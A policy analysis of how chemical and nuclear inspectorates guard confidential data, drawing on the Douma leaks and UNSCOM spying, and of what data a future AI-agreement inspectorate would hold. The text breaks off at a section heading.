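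Allied governments backed the Netherlands. NATO's secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, warned Russia to stop its "reckless" behaviour, according to DW's *Russia tried to hack OPCW, says Netherlands* (2018). Eleven days later the EU adopted a new system of sanctions for the use of chemical weapons but at first named nobody under it, Sanders-Zakre's *Russia Charged With OPCW Hacking Attempt* (2018) reported.

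In the December debate Sadet Karabulut, a Socialist member, condemned the Russian operation but added that documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former US intelligence contractor, showed that the United States had also spied on international organizations, including the United Nations and the IAEA. Sven Koopmans, speaking for the liberal VVD, answered that the cases were not comparable because the Russian operation concerned chemical weapons and people who had died. He had a point about the stakes, but Karabulut's objection bears on how far an inspectorate can rely on its host country. The Dutch acted with an ally's help against an adversary, and the case does not show that they would have acted as quickly against the ally.

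## Disclosure by staff and by member states

On or about 13 May 2019, an internal OPCW document about a chemical attack in Syria appeared on the website of the Working Group on Syria, Propaganda and Media, a group sympathetic to the Syrian government. The Dutch had stopped the GRU's car outside the OPCW's headquarters thirteen months earlier, but in this case investigators concluded that an employee had taken confidential files that he could access through his job. Governments likewise have access to the reports that an inspectorate sends them. They can also place their own spies among the inspectors, as the United States reportedly did in Iraq in the 1990s.

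### The Douma documents

The OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission investigated an attack on 7 April 2018 in Douma, near Damascus, in which more than 40 people died. Its final report, on 1 March 2019, found "reasonable grounds" to believe that a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, had been used as a weapon. In a document that appeared online, OPCW inspector Ian Henderson judged that two gas cylinders at the site had more likely been placed there by hand than dropped from the air.

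On 28 May, the OPCW's Director-General, Fernando Arias, responded that the mission had considered Henderson's information, and that three outside experts, working separately, had all reached the conclusions in the final report, according to the OPCW's *Remarks of the Director-General at the Briefing for States Parties* (2019). Henderson's paper also pointed to who might be responsible, which the mission had no mandate to decide, so Arias had told him to send it to a new team whose job was to identify perpetrators. According to Masterson's *Russia Disputes OPCW Findings* (2020), the investigative website Bellingcat and other independent reviewers concluded that the leaked papers did not undermine the final report.

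In October 2019 Brendan Whelan, a former inspector, told an invited panel in Brussels that the OPCW had manipulated the evidence to reach a predetermined conclusion. Whelan, who used the name "Alex", was the main author of the mission's first draft report. Al-Bab (2019), a website critical of the dissenters, recorded that WikiLeaks published one internal email on 23 November and five more documents on 14 December.

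### What the investigators found

Arias opened an investigation in July 2019 and put his deputy in charge, assisted by two investigators from outside the organization. They interviewed 29 current and former staff and outsiders, collected documents and examined email records. The OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) gives the results and refers to Henderson as "Inspector A" and Whelan as "Inspector B".

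Henderson had been at the OPCW's command post in Damascus and had helped the mission with measurements and samples. The investigators described his role as minor and found that he had not seen all the evidence, including the witness interviews and laboratory results. In July 2018 he contacted companies about an engineering study of the cylinders without permission, and the mission's leader told him to stop approaching outsiders. A month later he enlisted university professors anyway and told them, falsely, that the OPCW had officially hired them. He then obtained written authorization from a senior official who did not know about the mission leader's order.

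He gave the professors a USB drive that he said held only public material. A forensic examination showed that it contained files classified as Highly Protected, the highest of the OPCW's three levels. He also sent them drafts from his personal Gmail account, and he showed his assessment to at least seven colleagues who had no need to see it. When the assessment appeared online, he told officials that he was surprised but happy.

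Henderson was an insider, so he did not have to break through any technical defence. Authorization was a separate weakness, because one official could approve the contact without learning that another had forbidden it. A shared record of such decisions would have exposed the conflict.

Whelan's breaches were mostly conversations. He left the OPCW at the end of August 2018, after confirming in writing that he agreed with the mission's interim report. The investigators found that he continued to discuss Highly Protected information with staff, some of whom had no need to know it. He also knew of Henderson's assessment before it was published, although Henderson finished it more than five months after Whelan left.

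The investigators called the breaches "deliberate and premeditated". They did not find enough evidence that either man had sent the assessment to the website, and nobody has publicly established who did. Both men declined to give evidence, and Henderson would not name the people he had shown the assessment to. The OPCW responded by making confidentiality training compulsory for all staff and reviewing its rules. These measures may not stop someone who knows the rules and believes that breaking them is justified.

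### Whether the two were whistleblowers

Arias told member states that the inspectors "are not whistleblowers". He said they could not accept that the evidence did not support their views, and that they had seen only part of it.

Whelan (2026) describes repeated attempts to raise his concerns inside the organization. In March 2019 he wrote to Arias that the final report had left out the opinion of German toxicologists who, he says, had ruled out chlorine as the cause of the deaths. After receiving no answer, he asked for a meeting through a senior director and offered to travel to the Netherlands. Arias replied in June, reminding Whelan of his secrecy agreement. When Whelan later emailed two former colleagues, Arias's chief of cabinet told them that the instructions were "to not engage with this person". Whelan is a partisan witness, but he says that the OPCW itself produced this correspondence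 in the later legal case.

Whelan brought that case before the administrative tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes at many international bodies. According to Al-Bab's *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria claim employment tribunal's ruling proves them* (2026), the tribunal found that the OPCW had not followed due process in sanctioning him and awarded him 20,000 euros, though he had first sought 350,000. Whelan says the tribunal also ordered the OPCW to reverse the sanction. He calls the ruling a vindication and argues that the OPCW's filings confirmed that it had withheld evidence. Al-Bab replies that the case concerned disciplinary procedure and did not test his claims about Douma. The ruling supports his complaint that the OPCW treated him unfairly, but it does not show that he followed the rules.

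The case also shows a problem with the rules. An inspector who doubts a finding will want to discuss it with colleagues, but this is a breach if they have no need to know the underlying data. Whelan's position was weaker because he had left before the mission did most of its analysis. But his complaint concerned evidence he had seen while he worked there, and no public account describes anyone outside the management who could have examined it.

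### What Syria and Russia asked

Russia and Syria disputed the final Douma report within two months of its publication, and the OPCW, which normally avoids public argument about its investigations, published a reply, according to Al-Bab's *OPCW replies to Russian and Syrian critiques of its Douma report* (2019). Russia's note of 26 April 2019 made points about the cylinders very similar to those in Henderson's assessment. The assessment was published more than two weeks later, so Al-Bab suspected that Russia already had a copy.

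After the investigation, Syria's Permanent Mission to the OPCW sent eleven questions in its *Note Verbal* (2020). It asked why the OPCW had not dealt with the contents of the leaked papers if they were genuine, and why sharing data with three outside engineers was acceptable if sharing it with professors was a breach. It also asked what prevented the outside investigators from leaking, and how Henderson could have been outside the mission when the OPCW's notification of April 2018 listed him as a member.

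The OPCW answered that the investigation was meant to find out whether staff had protected confidential information, and that judging the information was outside its scope. It said that it had authorized the engineers' access and put controls on it, that the investigators had signed secrecy agreements and used laptops with encrypted disks, and that it had kept all the evidence. Its only response about the notification was to repeat that Henderson was not a member. It did not address Syria's request for the engineers' reports with names removed. Doing so might have shown how much it could disclose without exposing anyone.

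Russia asked for a meeting at which states could question everyone who had worked on the Douma case. In *Statement by H.E. Ambassador A. V. Shulgin* (2020), its ambassador to the OPCW complained that delegates could not ask questions at the February briefing and called the written answers "bureaucratic boilerplate". He asked which mattered more, "confidentiality, or the truth?" He also pointed out that the OPCW had still not introduced the whistleblower protection an external auditor recommended in 2015.

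Russia was a poor advocate for either principle. On 14 April 2018 Lavrov had read out parts of a confidential laboratory report on the Skripal poisoning and suggested that the poison was BZ, an incapacitating chemical. According to Al-Bab's *Denying the Obvious*, Russia had secretly obtained the report, which came from the laboratory in Spiez. The OPCW then had to explain that the BZ was in a control sample it had sent to check the laboratory's accuracy. Lavrov had published a genuine result without the information needed to interpret it. The auditor's recommendation was still reasonable, whatever Russia's motives for citing it.

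### Confidential reports in the press

The IAEA sends confidential reports on Iran to its member states, and journalists often obtain them within hours. The Associated Press saw one and reported its contents on 4 June 2026. Its story, published by ABC News as *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities* (2026), revealed that the agency could not give the size, composition or whereabouts of Iran's enriched uranium stockpile. Since the previous report in February, inspectors had visited only one Iranian nuclear facility, the Bushehr power plant. NDTV noted that the press also obtained the confidential report of May 2025, in which the IAEA accused Iran of collecting the agency's secret documents.

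An inspectorate can't keep reports from the governments that supervise it, and each additional recipient makes a leak harder to trace. Recipients also have reasons to leak. The Cyprus Mail (2026) observed that Washington could use the agency's February 2026 report to support its argument that Iran had not been open about its nuclear work. A diplomat who wants pressure on Iran gains from headlines just before the agency's board meets, and may be able to influence how a journalist interprets the report. A government that thinks the report is mild could leak it to ease that pressure. These motives are inferences, because leakers seldom explain themselves. The agency may also benefit from a leak, since the public learns of a host's refusal to cooperate without the agency breaking its own rules.

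The inspected state has the strongest objection to disclosure. In a note the IAEA published in 2021, Iran argued that releasing safeguards information about a state's nuclear material and facilities affects its rights and national security. Reports to governments contain much less than inspectors' raw data, but they can still show what the inspectors know. Iran itself appears to have benefited from such knowledge. According to OODA Loop's *Iran Used Secret U.N. Records to Evade Nuclear Probes* (2022), a summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, Iranian officials circulated secret IAEA documents among themselves, prepared cover stories and falsified records.

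### The UN Special Commission in Iraq

The United Nations Special Commission, or UNSCOM, shows how a government's intelligence service can use inspections. The Security Council created it through Resolution 687 in 1991 to oversee the elimination of Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. Governments lent it many of its experts and continued to pay them. It also depended on governments for intelligence, and an American U-2 spy plane photographed Iraq on its behalf.

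Some of the intelligence work was the commission's own policy. From 1996, inspectors listened to Iraqi communications to learn how Iraq was hiding weapons material. Scott Ritter, a former US Marine intelligence officer who organized much of this work, defended it in his memoir *Endgame* (1999) as a way to find hidden weapons. He has also acknowledged working with Israeli intelligence, with the commission's approval.

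The more serious allegation is that the United States used the inspections for its own purposes. In January 1999 The New York Times reported that unnamed American officials had confirmed that American spies worked undercover on the inspection teams. The State Department said publicly that the United States had helped the commission with its disarmament work, but denied that the United States had worked with the commission to undermine the Iraqi government.

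In March 1999 Barton Gellman of The Washington Post described a separate operation that the commission had not known about. The commission's cameras at Iraqi sites sent pictures to Baghdad by radio, through a chain of relay stations. According to Gellman, the American technicians who built the stations were intelligence operatives, and they hid antennas inside that could intercept Iraqi military communications. His account relied on unnamed government employees and on documents, and the U.S. government did not publicly confirm it.

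Richard Butler, who headed the commission from 1997, denied that it had spied for anyone. But his predecessor, Rolf Ekéus, told Swedish radio in 2002 that the United States and other countries had tried to use inspections to learn things outside the mandate, including Saddam Hussein's movements. His account does not prove that these attempts succeeded, but he had no obvious reason to invent them.

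If Gellman was right, encrypting the camera pictures would have made no difference, because the pictures were genuine and the spying equipment was in the stations that relayed them. Only an examination of those stations, by Iraq or someone independent of the country that supplied them, could have found the antennas. For years Iraq had accused the inspectors of spying while hiding weapons work from them, and the reports made the accusation more credible.

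The inspectors left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and the commission never returned to Iraq. A year later the Security Council replaced it with a new body, whose staff were UN employees. Its head, Hans Blix, accepted intelligence from governments but refused to trade inspection data for it, a policy he explains in *Disarming Iraq* (2004). Suspicion of inspectors has lasted, and Ynet's *Iran publishes ‘sensitive’ Israeli documents, alleges IAEA-Israel collusion* reports that unnamed Iranian sources claimed the IAEA had secretly passed confidential Iranian communications to Israel, though Iran has not proved this.

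### Stopping theft and misuse without silencing dissent

Encryption, separate networks and a vigilant host country protect an inspectorate against theft by outsiders, but misuse by people with legitimate access calls for other measures. An inspectorate can restrict access, log who opens each file and have someone independent check the equipment that governments supply. It can also give each government a slightly different copy of a report, so that a published page shows whose copy leaked, although this doesn't work if a journalist only paraphrases the text. An AI agreement that gave governments unfiltered inspection data would be much more exposed to leaks, because a leak could then contain the hosts' secrets as well as the inspectors' conclusions.

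Restrictions on access also make dissent harder. An inspector who believes that managers have suppressed evidence can usually prove it only with confidential documents. If the rules forbid showing those documents to anyone except the managers, the inspector must either stay silent or break the rules.

The courts that hear such disputes offer limited help. Francesco Zambon, a former World Health Organization official, took the WHO to the same tribunal as Whelan and won 15,000 Swiss francs because the tribunal found that it should have publicly distanced itself from a senior official's statements about him. The Whistleblowing International Network's *Public Statement on ILOAT Judgement in the case of Dr Franscesco Zambon* criticized the tribunal for not treating the matter as retaliation. Whelan waited six years for his ruling, and a judgment on employment rights comes too late to correct a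 finding.

One remedy would be to appoint a reviewer outside the chain of command who is cleared to read the whole file. Current and former inspectors could approach the reviewer without breaching confidentiality. The reviewer would check whether the investigating team had considered the disputed evidence, and could tell member states the answer without releasing the evidence. Such a reviewer might not have satisfied Henderson or Whelan, and would be one more person able to leak. But after Douma, member states could have heard from someone who had read all the evidence and did not answer to the Director-General. The reviewer would also need protection from dismissal if the governments that made the appointment disliked the answer.

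## How the OPCW and the IAEA protect inspection data

The OPCW's secrecy rules, which Henderson and Whelan broke, come from two documents. The Confidentiality Annex to the Chemical Weapons Convention sets out the principles in a few pages. The Policy on Confidentiality (OPCW, 2017), which member states adopted in 1997 and have amended several times, gives the working rules. The IAEA keeps its equivalent rules in Board of Governors documents and only summarizes them in public reports, so outsiders know less about them.

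### Three levels of classification

The OPCW's policy defines information broadly enough to include samples, dust and even inspectors' clothes, since a laboratory could learn something about the plant by analysing residues on them. Information becomes confidential if the state that supplied it says so, or if the Director-General judges that disclosure could damage that state or the working of the treaty. Staff then handle it at one of three confidentiality levels.

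| Level | Harm if it leaks | Typical contents |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Some harm to the treaty, a state, a firm or a person | General reports on verification, routine confidential letters, internal working papers |
| Protected | Substantial damage | Inspection reports, inspection plans and travel arrangements, unpublished details of production processes |
| Highly Protected | Serious damage | Samples and their analysis, site photographs, process diagrams, lists of customers and the quantities they bought |

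Declarations can have any of the three classification levels, because each state chooses the level for whatever it supplies. When OPCW staff write a document, the writer gives it a provisional level at least as high as that of its most sensitive source, and the Director-General or a delegate sets the final level. Sometimes the level has to be higher than that of any source, because combining facts can reveal much more than each does alone. If a host shows inspectors something sensitive without giving it a level, the inspectors must treat it as Highly Protected until the host decides otherwise.

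The OPCW cannot lower or remove a state's classification marking without that state's written consent, and a marking with no end date lasts indefinitely. These rules benefit host states, but they also encourage states to mark too much, since the extra work falls mostly on the OPCW. Under the policy, however, a state may not use classification to hide a violation or to avoid demonstrating compliance.

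### Who may read a file

A document's classification level determines how carefully staff must handle it, but not who may see it. Access depends on need to know, meaning that people may see only what their task requires, regardless of seniority. Every post has a written description of the confidential information its holder may use, and access to Highly Protected material requires written permission case by case. The Director-General settles disputes.

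The OPCW must also notify a state at least 30 days before clearing an employee to read confidential information about that state's territory. This gives the state time to object, for example if it suspects the employee of working for a rival's intelligence service, but neither document gives it a veto over office staff.

Several rules make it easier to trace a leak or limit the damage. Staff record who has seen a confidential item, and when. Anyone copying a Highly Protected document normally needs the consent of a second, senior person, and must number each copy. Where verification allows, staff also store information under codes instead of facility names, so a thief may not be able to tell which factory a stolen page describes.

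The policy refers to a "classified computer network" for electronic files. Only staff with the right clearance may access its servers, printers and backup devices, and someone has to supervise and record any maintenance. Users log in under their own names, and auditors regularly check the records of who opened confidential files. These records can help investigators after a leak.

The policy leaves the technical details to internal directives and does not specify whether this network is physically cut off from the internet. It therefore does not show whether a log-in captured in 2018 could have been used to open classified files.

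The OPCW's need-to-know rule has one large exception. Every member state is entitled to the data it needs to confirm that the others are complying, including their declarations and general reports on verification. Even a Highly Protected declaration can therefore reach many governments. They must protect it as they would comparable secrets of their own and, on request, tell the OPCW how they handle it and who has received it. Their answers could help trace a leak by a careless official, but a government that leaked on purpose would have little reason to answer honestly.

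The OPCW has stricter rules for releasing information to anyone outside this circle, such as another international organization or the press. The Director-General can publish general, unclassified material. Classified information about a state can be released if that state agrees. Otherwise the OPCW's Executive Council or its Conference must decide, and the Director-General must still seek the state's written consent. The Director-General can also propose conditions, such as showing a document on a screen during a meeting without handing out copies.

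Outside experts and laboratories need authorization from the Director-General or one delegated senior official and must sign secrecy agreements. The OPCW must inform the state whose information they will see.

Staff secrecy agreements lapse five years after employment ends, but the treaty's ban on disclosure has no end date. Most markings do not expire either, so a file may still be secret after the agreement of someone who read it has lapsed. The former employee would still have a duty under the treaty, but the OPCW might find it harder to enforce, because the policy identifies the secrecy agreement as the document for possible use in legal action.

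### What stays at the factory

The OPCW limits what intruders could steal from its headquarters in The Hague by taking as little information as it can from the plants it inspects. Process diagrams, customer lists, photographs and plans may stay at the plant, but headquarters then cannot consult them if somebody later questions a finding.

Inspectors also come across secrets that have nothing to do with chemical weapons. They may not write these down or discuss them, even with each other, and must return any such material to the host or destroy it under the host's supervision. The host receives a list and copies of what the team has gathered, and the team may not take away anything else the host considers confidential without its consent. If a document later becomes public, the host can check whether the inspectors had it.

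The precautions also cover physical objects. A team can clean its equipment, change clothes between areas or leave personal belongings outside. It can send contaminated equipment to The Hague under a joint seal, where a host representative can watch it being cleaned. If none of these measures works, the equipment stays behind. The host cannot use these measures to delay the inspection. It also cannot keep a fact out of the preliminary findings if the team still considers it relevant after consulting the host.

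### How declarations reach The Hague

States have traditionally sent classified documents to the OPCW by diplomatic pouch, a sealed bag that the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations bars other governments from opening or holding up. The pouch is slow, and delays can affect declaration deadlines and inspection planning. In 2014 the OPCW introduced the Secure Information Exchange System (SIX), which lets states send documents electronically.

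According to the OPCW's *Update on the Secure Information Exchange System* (2026), 69 member states had registered for the system by 21 April 2026, with 137 active users between them. By the same date, the OPCW had received 72 annual declarations on activities in 2025, 42 of them through the system.

Most of the states that had filed were therefore willing to do so electronically. But the OPCW has 193 members, and after almost twelve years nearly two thirds of them have not registered. Some may not trust the system, particularly since the GRU's attempt in 2018. Many states, however, have little to declare and rarely need to send anything classified. Others may lack the staff to set it up, which would fit with only 9 per cent of users coming from Africa. The OPCW does not give reasons why states have not registered, so the registration figure is weak evidence of distrust.

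States have sent 2,588 documents through SIX since 2014, and about 86 per cent of them were classified. The states that use the system evidently trust it with more than routine letters, although the OPCW has not said how many of the documents were Highly Protected.

The OPCW changed SIX's terms of use in 2025 so that it could send more classified material to states. That year it used the system to send notes about discrepancies to 44 states and, on two occasions, redacted declarations to 35 states. Only two states received the annual report on verification through SIX, but the OPCW intends to use it for the next report too. Eleven of its partner laboratories also use SIX, which protects their results on the way to The Hague but not on the laboratories' own networks.

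Intercepting a pouch exposes one delivery from one state, while breaking into the electronic system might expose documents from many states at once, depending on how long the OPCW leaves them there. However, the OPCW can update the electronic system when it finds a fault. It reports that it carries out regular updates and security audits, but it has not described the encryption or published the audit results.

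### What happens after a breach

The policy treats any unauthorized disclosure as a breach of confidentiality, regardless of intent or harm. Staff can also commit a violation without disclosing anything, if they ignore the handling rules and create a clear risk of disclosure. Leaving classified files on a retired server would probably be a violation of this kind.

The OPCW's Director-General must open an investigation if the facts support a reasonable belief that somebody has broken the rules, or if a member state alleges a breach. The first step is to establish whether there is a case to answer. If there is, and it affects a state's interests, the Director-General informs the Executive Council. While the inquiry continues, a suspect can lose pay, particular duties or access to information. If there is no result after three months, the Director-General should issue a progress report explaining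 the delay.

The investigation ends with two versions of a report. The full version goes to the people directly involved, including the accused and any state that complained. Any member state can ask for the other version, which leaves out the confidential material. If the investigators find a breach, they must assess whether it was deliberate, how much damage it did and whether anyone gained from it. The report should also propose changes to prevent another breach.

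Serving staff face the normal disciplinary procedure and can appeal. The Director-General can censure former staff in writing, bar them from working for the OPCW again, or take away financial entitlements such as those from the staff savings fund. The Director-General does not have to consult the Joint Disciplinary Committee first, so former staff have less protection when the OPCW decides their case. The tribunal that heard Whelan's complaint later found fault with the process the OPCW had used against him.

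Staff of international organizations are normally immune from national courts for their official acts. The Director-General can waive that immunity after a serious breach that has caused damage, and the state concerned should then begin legal proceedings. Any prosecution depends on that state's laws and its willingness to act.

If a government appears to be responsible, it must help the investigation and take legal action at home, and the Director-General can bring the matter to the Executive Council. A dispute between a state and the OPCW can go to the Confidentiality Commission, which has 20 members, four from each of the OPCW's five regions. Governments nominate the members, and the Conference appoints them for two years. They serve in a personal capacity and take no instructions from OPCW staff.

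The Commission first tries to mediate. If that fails, it writes a report with non-binding recommendations. It can make a binding decision only when two states in dispute have agreed to accept one. It is independent enough to judge a complaint against the Director-General, but it handles only disputes between states or between a state and the OPCW, so an inspector who believes that managers have misused the confidentiality rules cannot take a case there.

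The Chemical Weapons Convention exempts the OPCW from liability for breaches of confidentiality by its staff, and the OPCW's confidentiality policy leaves any compensation to individual states. If a staff member leaks a company's secrets, such as a customer list, the OPCW can punish that person, but the company bears the loss unless its own government offers a remedy.

### The IAEA's legal promises

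The IAEA's main promise to states is in INFCIRC/153, the model text it published in 1972 for safeguards agreements with states that have given up the right to nuclear weapons. Paragraph 5 requires the agency to take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets. The agency may not share what it learns about a state, except with its Board of Governors and with staff who need the information for safeguards work, and then only as far as necessary. The Board needs access because it has to act when a state may have broken its agreement. The agency may also publish summaries about nuclear material if the Board decides to and the states concerned agree.

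Many states have since accepted an additional protocol, a second agreement that gives the agency more information and wider access. When the IAEA introduced the protocol in 1997, its Board approved a formal system for protecting the additional data it would bring. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), the system combines classification, need-to-know access and several layers of security. The Department of Safeguards runs the system itself because the data are sensitive. It also trains staff in security and regularly tests whether the training works.

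### From the camera to Vienna

The IAEA reported that it applied safeguards for 190 states in 2024 and had more than 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations to cover. The host physically controls the building between inspectors' visits, so the data from cameras, seals and instruments needs authentication as well as encryption. Authentication shows that a record came from a particular device and that nobody has changed it.

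Authentication can use one key or two. With one, the device and the person checking its records share the same secret key, so anyone who can check a record can also forge one. With two, the device signs each record with a private key that never leaves it, and others check the signature with a public key. The public key cannot be used to forge records, so an agency can give it to the host so that the host can confirm the agency's records are genuine. For the same reason, theft of the public key from Vienna would not enable forgery.

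The IAEA has begun to replace one of its electronic seals with the Active Universal Asymmetric Seal, whose name suggests that it uses the two-key method. By mid-2025 the agency had installed the new seal at eight facilities in four states and finished designing a wireless version. A wireless seal needs less cabling, but someone near the plant might be able to pick up its signal, so its security would depend even more on the cryptography. The agency is also introducing a seal without electronics that inspectors can check on the spot, which reduces the need to send seals back to Vienna.

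Remote transmission lets the IAEA collect readings and pictures at its headquarters or regional offices without sending someone to fetch them. Its systems increasingly take the data directly from cameras and radiation sensors, which probably leaves fewer computers at the site to tamper with. The agency recently approved routine remote transmission from power reactors in the United Arab Emirates. Remote systems have been particularly useful in Ukraine, where the war has restricted inspectors' access.

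IAEA remote monitoring gives a host less control over individual items than an OPCW inspection does. A chemical plant can look through the inspectors' papers before they leave, whereas a nuclear plant agrees in advance to instruments and a connection that then send data for years. The host has to rely on the agency's assurance that only people entitled to the data receive it.

The agency in turn depends on governments for some of its equipment. National and regional authorities have supplied cameras, helped with system design and data security, and written software for analysing the data. The agency also shares some instruments with other authorities. Sharing saves money, and the agency may not be able to afford the equipment otherwise. But after the allegations about the relay stations in Iraq, it has good reason to do its own checks on donated equipment.

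### The network and the portal

States can submit reports through the State Declarations Portal, a secure website that the IAEA launched in 2017. It carries accounts of nuclear material, declarations under the additional protocol and information about facility designs, and it logs what each side has sent. By the end of June 2025, 127 states, the European Commission and the joint Brazilian-Argentine inspectorate had joined. Those states are about two thirds of the states with safeguards agreements, a much higher share than the OPCW's SIX has reached in a longer time. This gap does not show that states trust the IAEA more, because the portal also handles routine correspondence and the two bodies need different things from their members.

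The IAEA's safeguards department in Vienna keeps two computing environments. Both have the same defences against intrusion, but only the general-purpose network is connected to the internet. The department stores information with higher classification levels in the other.

States submit reports to the IAEA through a website, and many camera images arrive from abroad, so the agency has to move at least some of this data across the air gap. It has not published how it does this or how it checks the files for malware.

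The department has also introduced a chatbot built on a large language model. It runs offline on the agency's own computers, so staff do not have to send text to an outside company. The agency describes it as a tool for administrative support. If staff ever connected it to inspection files, it would also have to enforce need-to-know restrictions, or it could give employees information from files they had no right to open.

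The IAEA can apply the need-to-know principle only so far, because someone has to assemble the evidence. A State evaluation group, which has the expertise to assess all the relevant information about one country, plans the work there and evaluates the results. This keeps inspectors from missing a pattern spread over several files, but it also means that one insider in the group could know a great deal about that country.

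The IAEA has prepared a disaster recovery site in Tokyo, on the premises of the United Nations University, and is building up another at Seibersdorf, near Vienna. These sites would keep inspections going after a fire or a cyber attack, but any inspection data copied to them needs the same protection as the original.

### Differences between the two bodies

Because nuclear monitoring is continuous, the IAEA holds far more raw data centrally than the OPCW does. But under paragraph 8 of the IAEA's model agreement, a state can ask the agency to examine especially sensitive design information on the state's premises instead of sending it to the agency, as long as inspectors can look at it again there.

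The OPCW is more open than the IAEA about penalties for leaking confidential information. It publishes which penalties a leaker may face and who decides on them. The additional protocol requires the IAEA to have procedures for breaches of confidentiality, but the agency's 2025 account of its information security does not describe any penalties. IAEA employees may know the consequences of a leak, but a company whose plant the agency inspects would find them harder to discover.

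The OPCW is not liable for its staff's breaches of confidentiality. Under the IAEA's model agreement, however, claims for damage caused by safeguards are settled under international law, except for damage from a nuclear accident, which the agreement covers separately. A state could therefore bring a claim over a leak, but it would have to show that the agency was responsible and what damage the leak had caused. A company whose secrets leaked would need its government to bring the claim, since only the state and the agency are parties to the agreement.

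### Who checks the defences

At the OPCW, the Office of Confidentiality and Security runs the secrecy rules, and a separate Office of Internal Oversight audits them. The separation is sensible, but the Director-General supervises both the rules and the auditing. Member states learn about problems mainly from the Director-General, who is also responsible for preventing them, through an annual report that should include any losses of confidential information, any alleged breaches and how the OPCW investigated them.

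The IAEA's safeguards department reported that it had assessed its information security and corrected weaknesses. It has improved its ability to detect attacks on the internet-facing network and has been replacing the systems that control access to its premises, a project due to finish in early 2026.

Both organizations have external auditors, who mostly examine finances and management but whose work can touch on confidentiality. In 2015, for example, the OPCW's auditor recommended whistleblower protection. Neither the IAEA's 2025 report nor the OPCW's 2026 update mentions outsiders testing the organization's computer security. Such tests may well have happened without being reported, since an organization has good reason not to publish its weaknesses.

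An independent tester could give the full test results to the organization and tell governments only when the test took place, how serious the faults were and whether staff had fixed them. This would be safer than giving the full results to member states, since Russia belongs to both organizations. An attacker would learn little from the summary, and hosts would have more than the inspectorate's own word.

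## What an AI inspectorate would know

No AI inspectorate exists, so the data one would hold can only be inferred from the checks that researchers have proposed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, proposes that hosts make two kinds of declaration. The first covers how many AI chips a host owns and where they are. The second covers how the chips are used and would reveal much more, because it would include the host's training code, its training data, the questions users put to its models, and the models' weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model.

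How much of this the inspectorate needs would depend on the wording of the agreement. If states only capped the number of chips each may own, Baker and colleagues note, inspectors could ignore what the chips were doing. A rule about how companies train their models would require inspectors to examine the code. Of the eight proposals that *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares, seven use on-site inspectors, five use tamper-proof cameras and three would re-run a host's declared work to see whether the results match. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cautions that inspections are labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. To know what happened between visits, an inspectorate would therefore need sensors and logs, and would collect far more data.

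Several of these proposals would let protected computers examine the most sensitive items and pass on only a result. An inspectorate that instead sent copies to its headquarters, as the IAEA does with many camera pictures, would build up an archive that could be stolen. Rivals could then gain commercially, a hostile state could choose military targets, a thief could run a stolen model, and the people named in the files could be in danger.

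### Chips and buildings

A chip register would help inspectors notice when chips disappear or turn up in an undeclared data centre. Scher and Thiergart propose that owners report their chips to a central regulator and update the entry after every sale. Inspectors would then look for a random sample of the chips at each site. Baker and colleagues propose tracking chips from the factory until their destruction.

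The register could include chips held by small organizations. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit anyone from keeping more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips provide outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about 500,000 dollars in 2025, so the limit would probably affect some universities and small firms. At a kilobyte per chip, a register of a million chips would take up only a gigabyte.

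A company could learn from the register how fast a competitor was expanding, and a hostile state could use it to choose targets. Baker and colleagues acknowledge the military risk, but point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. They add that states can deter attacks and shield buildings. This is less reassuring for a country that hosts data centres but could not deter a stronger neighbour. Burglars could also use the register to find small sites full of expensive, portable goods. Its entries would stay sensitive until the chips moved or wore out, probably for several years.

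The inspectorate might need only approximate chip locations. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a method that estimates a chip's location from how long the chip takes to answer trusted servers. It rates this method as not invasive and short-notice requests to send chips back as relatively invasive. A thief who stole the timing data would probably learn which region a chip was in, but not which building.

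Facility designs would be more useful to an attacker. The IAEA checks the plans of nuclear plants and inspects the plants during construction to make sure they have no hidden rooms, and Baker and colleagues suggest doing the same for data centres. Inspectors might also have to trace power cables and look for unmetered backup generators. The resulting plans would show an attacker which substation or cooling plant to destroy to shut down the site. They might amount to a few gigabytes and would stay sensitive for the life of the building.

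### Cameras, power meters and network taps

Scher and Thiergart suggest pointing cameras at the chips to show whether anyone has removed, added or swapped any. No proposal includes an estimate of how much footage this would produce, but a video camera recording four megabits a second produces about 16 terabytes a year. Taking still pictures at intervals, as the IAEA does, would produce far less. The footage would have little commercial value, but it would show technicians' faces and shift patterns, which someone could use to find an employee to bribe or threaten.

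If power meters showed that a host's chips drew more electricity than its declared jobs needed, the inspectorate would have a reason to ask what else the chips were doing. The readings would also interest competitors, because a thief could often use them to work out when a company had started and finished training a new model. A large training run tends to keep thousands of chips busy for weeks, while the power used to answer users' questions is more likely to rise and fall with demand. The host could hide the timing by making its training less efficient, by perhaps 20 per cent according to Scher and Thiergart. The readings would lose much of their commercial value once the company released the model.

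Scher and Thiergart also suggest giving inspectors temporary access to a host's code, so they can record the power pattern of an approved job and compare later readings with it. A host that stole those reference patterns would know which power readings its forbidden work had to match to pass as approved.

Network taps record data passing between the computers in a data centre, so that inspectors can compare it with the declared work. A link between servers can carry around 100 gigabytes a second, enough to fill a one-terabyte disk in ten seconds, so Baker and colleagues expect taps to keep only random samples. These samples could contain fragments of model weights or users' questions, so they would be more sensitive than ordinary traffic records.

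*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a time-stamped fingerprint of all traffic into and out of the data centre. The host stores the traffic and later has to show that its declared work matches the fingerprints. These fingerprints, called commitments, are typically 32 bytes long and do not reveal the data behind them. A stolen list of commitments would still show when the site was busy. Someone who already had a leaked file could also confirm that it was genuine by matching its fingerprint to one on the list.

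### Weights, code and data

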